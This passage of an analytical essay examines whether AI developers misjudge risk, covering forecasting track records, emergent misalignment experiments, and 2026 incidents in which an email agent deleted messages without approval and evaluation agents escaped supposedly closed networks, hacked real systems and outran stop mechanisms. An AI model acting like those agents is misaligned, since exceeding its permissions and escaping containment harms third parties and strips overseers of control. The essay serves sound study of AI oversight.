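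O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support the idea of enchantment at a distance, but the support is fairly thin. They found a wide range of opinions among researchers, but they didn't survey the managers and investors who should be the most certain. They did compare researchers with the British public, who were less positive about AI's benefits, the opposite of what enchantment at a distance would suggest. In the official survey, 36% of the public said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, and fewer than 1% of the researchers agreed. That would fit MacKenzie's trough if the public counts as an alienated outsider, but it can't show whether uncertainty dips among the groups in between.

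The interviews raise another difficulty, because it matters what people are certain about. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One participant who had worked at such a company attributed the difference to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". Here, the researchers closer to the work were more certain about progress, and many were also more concerned about its dangers, while the academics were more doubtful about both.

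The interviewees also described pressures on each side that have little to do with evidence. A professor called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia", and a PhD student said academics who raise an intelligence explosion risk looking like crackpots. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged such discussions. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. This may lead them to exaggerate the danger as well.

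A better test of the trough would focus on one company. The engineers who ran the safety tests, the managers who used the results and some outside critics could each give a range for how often an agent will break its rules in the next 10,000 tasks. If MacKenzie's account is right, the managers will give the narrowest ranges. Comparing the ranges with the agent's actual record after those tasks would show whether the managers were also the least accurate.

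### How the most hopeful group ends up building

The people who build a risky system may underestimate the danger even if everyone in the field reasons without bias. Suppose that ten groups could build the same system and each makes its own estimate of the risk:

estimate = true risk + random error

The errors in the groups' risk estimates average zero, so no group leans toward optimism or pessimism. But the group with the lowest estimate has the most reason to go ahead, and its estimate is probably low partly because of an error that made the risk look smaller. If the errors follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the truth. For example, if the true risk is 20% and the errors have a standard deviation of five percentage points, the lowest of the ten estimates will average about 12%.

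Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any member of a group can act alone and the consequences affect everyone. Suppose each group in the example will build if its own estimate is below 15%. A single group would mistakenly build about one time in six, and the chance that at least one group does so rises with the number of groups.

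| Groups able to build | Average error of the lowest estimate, in standard deviations | Chance that at least one group builds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | −0.56 | 29% |
| 5 | −1.16 | 58% |
| 10 | −1.54 | 82% |
| 20 | −1.87 | 97% |

Training the builder to avoid wishful thinking or the illusion of control would not reduce its serious overoptimism, because it never had those biases. An observer who compared its estimate with the truth might still blame them. Comparing estimates before anyone builds would help a lot, because the average of all ten would usually be close to the truth. A group could also correct for the curse by itself, by suspecting that its own estimate is too low if it finds that no other group is willing to go ahead.

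The real situation is less extreme in some respects. AI companies read the same research and hire from one another, so their errors are probably related, as the embankment engineers' errors may have been. If the correlation between any two groups were 0.5, the lowest of ten estimates would be about 1.1 standard deviations too low, though the average of all ten would also be less reliable. Several companies are also building advanced AI, not just the most hopeful one. If the five most hopeful of ten independent groups all went ahead, their estimates would be about 0.7 standard deviations too low on average.

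The model also assumes that groups decide whether to build based on their estimates of the risk. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* describe "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. A company that thinks the risk is 20% may build anyway because it expects its rivals to, and it may believe it would be more careful than they are. To the extent that companies reason like this, those that build need not be especially optimistic about the technology and may only be optimistic about their own carefulness. This would be overplacement if too many of them believed they were more careful than their rivals.

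### Selection among individual researchers

The same process can affect who takes which job. Participants at AI companies told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the leading companies. These people believe AI will advance very far, and some are very worried about it, so hiring them doesn't necessarily make a company less worried. But their moves could mean that company researchers and academics already disagreed before they had different employers.

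People can also leave because of their views. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic because, in his words, the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Each such resignation makes the remaining staff slightly more hopeful on average without changing anyone's opinion. Not everyone with such concerns leaves, however, and Hubinger stayed despite thinking the risk was above 10%.

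Selection should also make safety researchers too pessimistic. Suppose again that everyone's estimate of the risk has random error but no bias, and that the most worried tenth of researchers go into safety work. Even if everyone was judging the same risk, the safety researchers' estimates would be about 1.75 standard deviations too high on average. If the least worried tenth went to build the systems, their estimates would be too low by the same amount. Each group's estimates could then seem clearly biased to the other.

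An effect of this size could easily explain the most striking result in Field's survey, a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations between the academics and the safety researchers on the off-switch statement. The safety researchers may have understood the problem better, or they may have chosen safety research because they already doubted the off switch. The second explanation is harder to rule out because most of them were recruited from a single fellowship, which also selects its members, who then spend months talking to one another.

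As with the toxicologists, following the same people into their jobs would help to separate selection from other causes. Many PhD students in machine learning go to AI companies, universities or safety organisations each year, and a survey could record their views before they applied and again two years later. It would have to keep following people who resigned, or it would lose those who had become most alarmed.

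## How well AI experts have predicted AI progress and model behaviour

Some AI researchers have put dates and probabilities on near-term events, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the predictions with what happened. Nobody can yet do this for researchers' opinions about extinction or whether advanced systems could be switched off. Almost all of the predictions that can be checked concern what AI systems can do, so they are evidence of how well researchers understand the technology, and only indirect evidence of how well they judge their control of it.

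### A tournament held just before ChatGPT

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which tested whether people with opposing views about threats to humanity could change each other's minds. The institute invited superforecasters and experts on the various threats, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The tournament, which ended a month before ChatGPT came out, had 169 participants and 172 questions. The outcomes of 38 questions were known by 2025.

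The table shows the probability each group assigned to the results that AI systems went on to achieve. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are benchmarks (standard tests) for AI systems, covering competition mathematics, general academic knowledge and understanding of long texts, respectively. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI systems achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
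|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more, but the experts' misses are not large enough to prove a bias. Suppose each figure is the chance a group gave to progress at least that fast. If the four questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would do as badly as the experts about 13% of the time, and as badly as the superforecasters less than 1% of the time. The questions weren't independent, because a better language model tends to score higher on all of them. One shared error could have caused every miss, as with the embankment engineers.

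The AI experts may have come closer than the superforecasters partly because specialists expect a lot from their own technology. The tournament's climate experts also predicted faster progress than the superforecasters, but green technology advanced more slowly than either group expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median climate expert $3.50. The climate experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than the superforecasters did. Two fields are too few to show that specialists generally expect faster progress, but the AI experts' better results may owe something to luck.

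Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts on each subject were about equally accurate. Individuals did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so a company that could ask twenty engineers for an estimate has good reason not to rely on one.

The two groups disagreed much more about extinction. According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. The experts' benchmark forecasts were less wrong, but this is little reason to favour their extinction estimate, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk.

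### A panel that forecasts every month

Since June 2025 the institute has run a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which tracks what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public believe AI will be able to do (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel has more than 330 experts and about 60 superforecasters.

In late 2025 the panel predicted how well AI systems would do on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

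The five-year forecast seems to have been too low, since the system appeared to pass it within weeks, but the size of the error is less certain. A reader of the results pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. With so few problems, the system's underlying success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 12% to 62%.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast what the evaluation group METR calls a time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI system can complete with a given success rate. The longest horizon at 80% success was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey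 closed.

The superforecasters seem to have learned from their earlier misses. They had been the more sceptical group in 2022, but by 2026 their median forecast for eight-hour tasks was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as the experts had.

The two groups also gave similar answers about serious harm. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage was 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. Such an event would be much milder than extinction, so the similar estimates don't show that the old disagreement has gone away.

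The same survey shows how expecting slow progress can lead to a low estimate of danger. Experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, first assuming slow progress up to 2030 and then assuming rapid progress.

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

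Suppose, to simplify, that these are the only two possibilities. Someone who accepts the figures for 2100 and thinks rapid progress is 20% likely should put the risk at 3.6%. If rapid progress is really 60% likely, the estimate should be 6.8%. This person would have underestimated the risk by almost half without overestimating how well people can control AI.

### A good score for a bad prediction

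Between August and September 2025, LEAP's expert panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems since the prize began in 2000. The median expert's estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

Experts with low estimates often doubted that language models could do creative mathematics. One wrote that Olympiad problems are "solvable with known techniques", whereas a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. Experts with high estimates often cited a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem.

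In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI agents, that settles the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median estimate of when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who also forecasts for LEAP, had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

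The experts' 10% forecast for 2027 will probably score well because of the rule for resolving the question. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a solution counts only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises it, at least two years after publication. A proof from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028, so the answer for 2027 will be "no" and a forecast of 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01. Someone who foresaw the proof but ignored the rule and said 60% will get a much worse score of 0.36.

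Mayland had noticed the rule, so he gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030, twice the median expert's figure. Some of the other low forecasts were also based on the rule, but those based on doubts about the technology will score just as well. Telling the two groups apart requires reading the forecasters' written reasons.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a forecasting survey around the start of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results. Most of the 421 participants found the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction.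 The participants resembled the AI safety community more than the field as a whole.

The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
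| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Some participants had better starting information than the second column shows. OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey, and o3 had already raised the top score to 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-Bench Verified. The close forecasts were still impressive, especially compared with LEAP's. But a median can be accurate even when most of the individual forecasts are not. On RE-Bench, some participants predicted scores above 1.82, which is roughly the highest the test allows.

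The low forecast for Cybench had two apparent causes. Some participants argued that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, since these would suggest that their models could be used in cyberattacks. This second group may have judged the technology correctly but been wrong about what companies would publish.

OpenAI rated its models' risk in several areas as low, medium, high or critical, and participants also estimated the chance that the rating would rise in three of them. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

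Participants' forecasts were furthest off on the weapons question. Many argued that models wouldn't invent new kinds of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the rating could also rise if a model gave meaningful help to someone with basic training. Participants paid too little attention to this more ordinary danger and didn't expect it within the year.

Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. This result, like the tournament's, is little help in deciding whose long-term views to trust.

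### Why forecasts were too low, and whose were too high

One reason Todd gives for his errors is that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last. His forecasts were therefore often halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. Moore and Healy's formula for combining a prior expectation with new evidence produces the same kind of compromise. Compromising was a reasonable response to noisy data, but the faster trend continued, so his forecasts were too low.

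His other mistake was to assume that benchmark scores rise in equal steps. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a score that hardly changes for a year may then rise quickly. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had already reached 94% by September 2026.

Neither mistake involves wishful thinking. It would have led people who wanted AI to succeed to predict too much progress, but most of the forecasters predicted too little. The AI Digest's participants were among the most frightened of AI, and their benchmark forecasts were usually close, which is evidence against the idea that frightened people played down AI progress to comfort themselves.

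The leaders of AI companies made the opposite error and expected progress too soon. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen. This is one writer's impression of public statements, few of which gave a probability, and executives have commercial reasons to promise a lot. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years, also predicted slightly faster progress than has occurred. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the same authors, estimates that progress has been 70 to 90% as fast as they predicted.

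The executives who approve new models seem, if anything, to have expected powerful systems sooner than they arrived. This complicates the argument that developers misjudge their control because they don't see such systems coming. An executive could still overestimate both what the next model can do and how well its safeguards will work.

People can also misjudge AI systems that they are already using. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to find out whether AI tools made software developers faster. The developers expected the tools to speed them up and afterwards believed they had, but the tools had slowed them down. AI tools have improved so much since then that the trial's productivity result is out of date. But the developers misjudged the tools' effect even though they had just done the work themselves. Engineers could make a similar mistake if they judge a safeguard by how helpful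 it feels.

### A safety result that researchers did not expect

Predicting how well a model will do on a test is different from predicting how it will behave. An example of the second problem is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and received code with a hidden security flaw. Evans described the results on the podcast AXRP. The trained model sometimes suggested a large dose of sleeping pills when someone said they were bored, and sometimes listed leading Nazis when asked which historical figures to invite to dinner. The original model almost never gave such answers.

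The team then changed the training examples to find the cause. Training on secure code produced little or no misalignment. The effect also mostly disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. So the flaws alone were not enough, and the assistant's deception seemed to matter. Evans suggests that training made malicious answers more likely by making the assistant's whole character more malicious, which carried over to other subjects.

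The team found this by accident. They were testing whether models could describe their own habits when they noticed that the model trained on insecure code rated itself as poorly aligned. Betley then asked it ordinary questions. Evans says he was sceptical at first, because heavy training on a narrow task might have broken the model and made its answers random.

Before publishing their finding that training language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment, Owain Evans and his colleagues asked other researchers about possible results without revealing the real ones. The researchers did not expect what the team had found. Evans called this "a little survey" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, so it probably can't support precise conclusions about the field. The supplement to the *Nature* version of the work, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*,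 says the team knows of nobody who had predicted this type of behaviour.

The survey was unusual in recording people's expectations before they knew the result, which many would probably have called obvious afterwards. But the survey doesn't show that the researchers were badly calibrated. Suppose they consider 100 possible experimental results and correctly think each is 5% likely. About five will occur, and scientists will be most eager to publish those. A survey about only those five would make well-calibrated researchers look badly calibrated. A fair test would ask about a large set of experiments chosen in advance, including those that turn out to have unsurprising results.

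### Whether the effect is as broad as it sounds

The size of the researchers' error also depends on the strength of the effect, which varied between question sets. The trained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected, but only about 6% on a preregistered set.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger effect with different training data. The researchers trained small models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Some of these models gave misaligned answers to general questions 40% of the time. Nearly all their answers were coherent, which suggests that training had not merely broken them.

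One critic thought both sets of results were overstated. The critic argued that the original rate on preregistered questions, 5.7%, was indistinguishable from the 5.2% of a "jailbroken" model that had lost its usual refusals. The critic also argued that the newer experiments made the task easier by training models on bad advice and then asking them for advice, a shorter step than going from faulty code to praise for Nazis.

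Turner and colleagues replied that the disagreement was partly about what counts as broad. They thought it significant that a model trained to recommend the wrong vitamin would also suggest murdering a husband. They also pointed to OpenAI research in which models that learned to cheat on tasks became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight.

The critic is right that the 20% figure should be reported alongside the 6% figure. But a low rate doesn't make the problem harmless. Evans notes on the AXRP podcast that a malicious system has no need to reveal itself when someone asks about a dinner party, so answers to neutral questions may miss some of the misalignment. A low rate also makes the problem easy to overlook in a short round of tests.

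Testing a smaller model first could also mislead developers. According to the *Nature* supplement, the effect of insecure code was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o and almost absent in GPT-4o-mini. A developer who trained GPT-4o-mini on the data might have concluded that it was safe to use on a larger model.

Later work suggests this can happen in ordinary development. Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic researchers reproduced the effect with something close to the company's normal training, after a model learned to cheat on some coding tasks. He also described models Anthropic had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that staff could test how dangerous such models might be. These models turned out to have some malicious tendencies. By his account, staff hadn't realised this and had been using them to develop other models. This is closer to a real misjudgment of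 control than anything in the forecasting surveys, because the developers chose the training themselves and were wrong about what it had produced.

### When a low forecast weakens safeguards

A developer can underestimate what an AI system can do without overestimating their control of it. For example, a developer who expects a model to be weak may still keep it disconnected from the internet, and nothing goes wrong if the model turns out to be strong. The staff who used Anthropic's unrestricted models instead misjudged how the models would behave, which they could have done even if they had known exactly how capable the models were.

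Underestimating AI progress can lead developers to overestimate their control when they design safeguards for the system they expect. In the AI Digest survey, the median participant expected the best model to fail 38% of Cybench's tasks, but it failed only 18%. Suppose a company had protected its test environment with barriers about as hard to break as the tasks in that 38%. Roughly half of those barriers would not have stopped the actual model. If the company didn't know this, it would have overestimated its control, even if its engineers had assessed each barrier correctly against the weaker model they expected.

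The harm from a low forecast depends on how a company uses it. The survey's 30% forecast for weapons risk was too low, judging by what happened, but it was high enough to justify preparing. A company that started work on safeguards only when a danger became more likely than not would have been unprepared, while one with the same forecast that started at 20% could have been ready.

Companies can correct some of these errors by testing each new model before release, which makes forecasts less important. But they have to decide how to contain a model during those tests before they know what it can do, so that decision still depends on a forecast.

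## A deleted inbox and test systems that were not isolated, 2026

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an AI agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It deleted hundreds of messages. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and shut down all the processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation: "Got overconfident because this workflow had been working on my toy inbox for weeks."

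Unlike the gamblers, traders and embankment engineers, Yue works on AI safety, and the misjudgment she described was her own.

### What the small inbox could not test

Yue expected the agent to behave well on her large inbox because it had behaved well on a small one. But a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. When a long session reaches that limit, the agent's software compresses the earlier text in a step called compaction. Yue said her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction and that the agent lost her instruction to wait in the process.

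If the small inbox couldn't trigger compaction, using it for more weeks wouldn't have revealed this problem. By the 3/n rule, 30 sessions without a mistake would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 10%, but only for similar sessions, and none of them would have tested what happens after compaction.

Yue also relied on an instruction, rather than a technical barrier, to prevent deletions. The instruction was part of the text the agent was processing, so it could disappear along with the rest. A permission setting that let the agent read messages but not delete them would have worked even if the agent lost the instruction. As another precaution, Yue had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files. That may have made unwanted deletions less likely, but it couldn't rule them out.

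Finally, she needed a way to stop the agent if it went wrong. She doesn't mention having tried to stop it from her phone beforehand, and when she needed to, she couldn't. She was able to shut it down only once she reached the computer. If an agent deletes three emails a second, it will delete 360 during a two-minute delay. A rehearsal on the toy inbox would have exposed this problem, but not the one with compaction.

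The agent later apologised and told Yue it had saved a rule to get explicit approval before acting. A saved rule may survive compaction better than a line in a conversation, but anyone relying on it would still be trusting the agent to follow an instruction.

The diagnosis is uncertain. Compaction is Yue's explanation, and she hadn't worked out whether a leftover instruction also played a part. "Overconfident" is her word too, and she used it after the emails were gone. If she had put the risk at 5% beforehand and accepted it for convenience, the loss could simply have been bad luck. The story also spread because of her job. Nobody knows how many other people gave an agent the same access and lost nothing, so we can't tell from this incident how often such trust is misplaced.

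### Why people check a reliable system less

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a machine less closely once it has proved reliable. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system watched the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. People whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of the faults it missed, compared with about four-fifths for those whose system varied in reliability. The problem largely disappeared when watching the gauges was their only task. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure it.

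This fits Yue's case fairly well, since weeks of steady success would have given her little reason to stand by the computer. But checking less can be reasonable, because an agent that needs constant watching saves no time, and a mistake on a toy inbox does no harm. It becomes an error when someone keeps supervision just as light after the stakes have risen.

Mere exposure, another bias on Critch's list, explains less. Robert Zajonc showed in 1968 that people come to like nonsense words and unfamiliar faces more after seeing them repeatedly, without learning anything new about them. The review of 208 experiments that Critch relied on found a moderate average effect. Yue, however, learned something each time the agent handled the toy inbox correctly, so her trust had a better basis than familiarity. People can also like a system without believing they can stop it. Researchers could test whether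 exposure alone raises trust in an agent by letting people watch it work for weeks without showing them whether it had succeeded.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on scalable oversight, which give more direct evidence on how people check an AI system's answers. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, so an evaluator who expects a system to be right may look for reasons to agree with it.

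For their first experiment, they recruited 192 people online and asked them questions that were hard without specialist knowledge. Participants could consult GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and they knew it was usually but not always correct. They gave probabilities for the possible answers before and after talking to it. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which should make it harder to consider only one side. This improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

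In the second experiment, participants read long answers from the same model and could check them online. Some also had research guidance written by the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong.

Trusting the system was not irrational in itself. A person who knows nothing about a subject and always accepts the answer of a model that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time, which may be better than she could do alone. But for oversight, her research should lower her confidence in the wrong answers, and in this experiment it didn't. The cause may not have been purely psychological, because some websites could have contained the same mistakes as the model.

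The problem may get worse as models improve. Recchia and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. The stronger the adviser, the more often judges agreed with it and the less accurate they became. Still, none of these experiments tested AI developers, who know their systems far better than people recruited online.

Developers sometimes overrule automated warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which the company trains models. Those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The reviewers may have discounted the warnings because they expected the environments to be sound. But they may also have seen so many false alarms that dismissing a warning was usually right, and the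 company didn't report how many dismissals were correct.

### What staff believed about the test systems

To test whether a model could carry out cyberattacks, AI companies give it a practice target, normally on a closed network. They often turn off the safeguards used in customers' versions to measure everything the model can do. Such a test is safe only if the network really is closed.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which test environments were not isolated from the internet. Staff believed that the environments, built by an outside partner, Irregular, had no internet access, and the models' prompts included this claim. But a misconfiguration had left access open, and the models entered the systems of real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*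 (2026), neither company knew about the open connection, which resulted from a misunderstanding between them.

Anthropic learned of the problem because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 23 July Anthropic began searching its records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, so the false belief had gone uncorrected for about seven months.

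Because of that belief, it seemed safe to run the models without their usual safeguards, and staff generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards. Anthropic later admitted that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense". Three independent layers that each stop 90% of escape attempts would let through one in 1,000. If staff leave out two of the layers because they trust the third, one in ten would get through.

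OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's technical report. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents moving through the network in unintended ways. The staff on call decided the test could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen similar activity and agents reaching the internet without permission. In July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

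*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 20 September another OpenAI agent got online from a closed training environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The company was good at detecting the problem but much less able to stop the agent than it had thought.

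OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to keep testing the containment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Anthropic's changes mainly added the missing layers. A monitor now blocks attempts to leave a test environment as they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asks its partners to verify before every test that the environment is closed. Prompts should include the instruction "You should not access the internet" instead of the claim that the model has no access, because that claim may be false.

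Axios reports that Meta's models also hacked real systems during testing, and Google has confirmed that its models did the same. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given agents internet access, and in a small number of runs they acted against real people and systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its evaluations after tightening access and adding live monitoring.

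AISI doesn't sell models, so commercial pressure can't fully explain the incidents. Its mistake also differed from Anthropic's, because AISI's staff knew the connection was open but misjudged what the agents would do with it.

### The base rate that is missing

The incidents look extremely rare or alarmingly common depending on the comparison. The figures in the table come from Anthropic's July account and September assessment.

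| Comparison | Rate of harmful action |
|---|---|
| 6 runs out of 141,006 in the first search | 1 in 23,500 |
| 7 runs out of about 481 million records in the wider search | 1 in 69 million |
| Claude Mythos 5 in a re-creation of a misconfigured test | About 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the same re-creation | About 30% |

The first two rates may be low partly because most of the runs never had an open connection. The wider search included many tests and training tasks unrelated to hacking. The July account doesn't include the number of runs, out of 141,006, that could reach the internet, which is needed to work out how models behave when isolation fails. The last two rates are better evidence of that behavior, but the re-creation was artificial, and Anthropic is unsure how well the results apply to real systems.

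The searches could also have missed cases. Anthropic relied on AI agents for the first search because there were so many records and it wanted to disclose quickly, and the agents overlooked the set that contained the fourth incident. In the wider search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million records picked out by an automatic filter and found all four known incidents and nothing else as serious. This result is reassuring, but a Claude model might share blind spots with the models it was checking. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

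None of these figures measures the staff's judgment. Measuring it would require a list of all the test environments that staff had called closed, how sure they were about each, and how many turned out to be open. If they had been 99% sure that each of 300 environments was closed, they would have been perfectly calibrated if three were open and badly overconfident if 30 were. The published incidents are consistent with either possibility.

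### Bias or ordinary engineering error

Misconfigured networks are a very old problem, and people make such mistakes even when they have no illusions about AI. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos took this view of the OpenAI breach in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, calling it more of "a containment story than an attacker story". He thought Anthropic's disclosure taught the same lessons.

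Hindsight bias could make such a mistake look more foolish than it was. This is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once one knows it. Yudkowsky's chapter on global risks describes an experiment about a city that chose not to pay someone to watch a drawbridge for flood risk. Some participants learned only what the city had known at the time, and 76% of them thought the risk too small to justify precautions. Others also learned that a flood had happened, and 57% of them judged the city negligent. A third group learned of the flood but was explicitly warned against hindsight bias, and 56% of them still judged the city negligent.

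Outside criticism of the AI companies has the same weakness. An expert named Woodward told Scientific American that letting OpenAI's agent get as far as it did was "probably slightly reckless in some ways". He may be right, but he already knew that the agent had broken into Hugging Face.

Even the decision to let OpenAI's test continue after the June alert could have been reasonable. Suppose a monitor raises an alert in 90% of runs with a real escape and in 1% of harmless runs, and that one run in 10,000 involves an escape. About 99% of the alerts will then be false, so a person who ignores every alert will usually be right. Stopping the test would still be worthwhile if an escape would do more than about 112 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. Staff who consider only whether an alert is probably false could judge that probability correctly and still make the wrong decision.

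But the June alert wasn't that kind of false alarm, because staff had confirmed that the agents were doing something unintended. The earlier sightings make the decision to let the test go on look more like normalization of deviance. Axios doesn't report what the people on call knew about those sightings or why they made that decision, so its account doesn't settle the question. OpenAI wrote that, with "the benefit of hindsight", "some early signals identified in this report could have ...".

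The failed automatic stop in September is harder to attribute to hindsight. OpenAI said it had expected the run to stop, and a serious breach two months earlier had already drawn attention to this kind of problem. But a single failure can't show how confident the company had been.

In its first explanation of the incidents, in July, Anthropic judged them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that they were in a simulation. It also noted that its most recent model had stopped once it recognised that a system was real. Anthropic said this pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but that it would need more tests to be sure.

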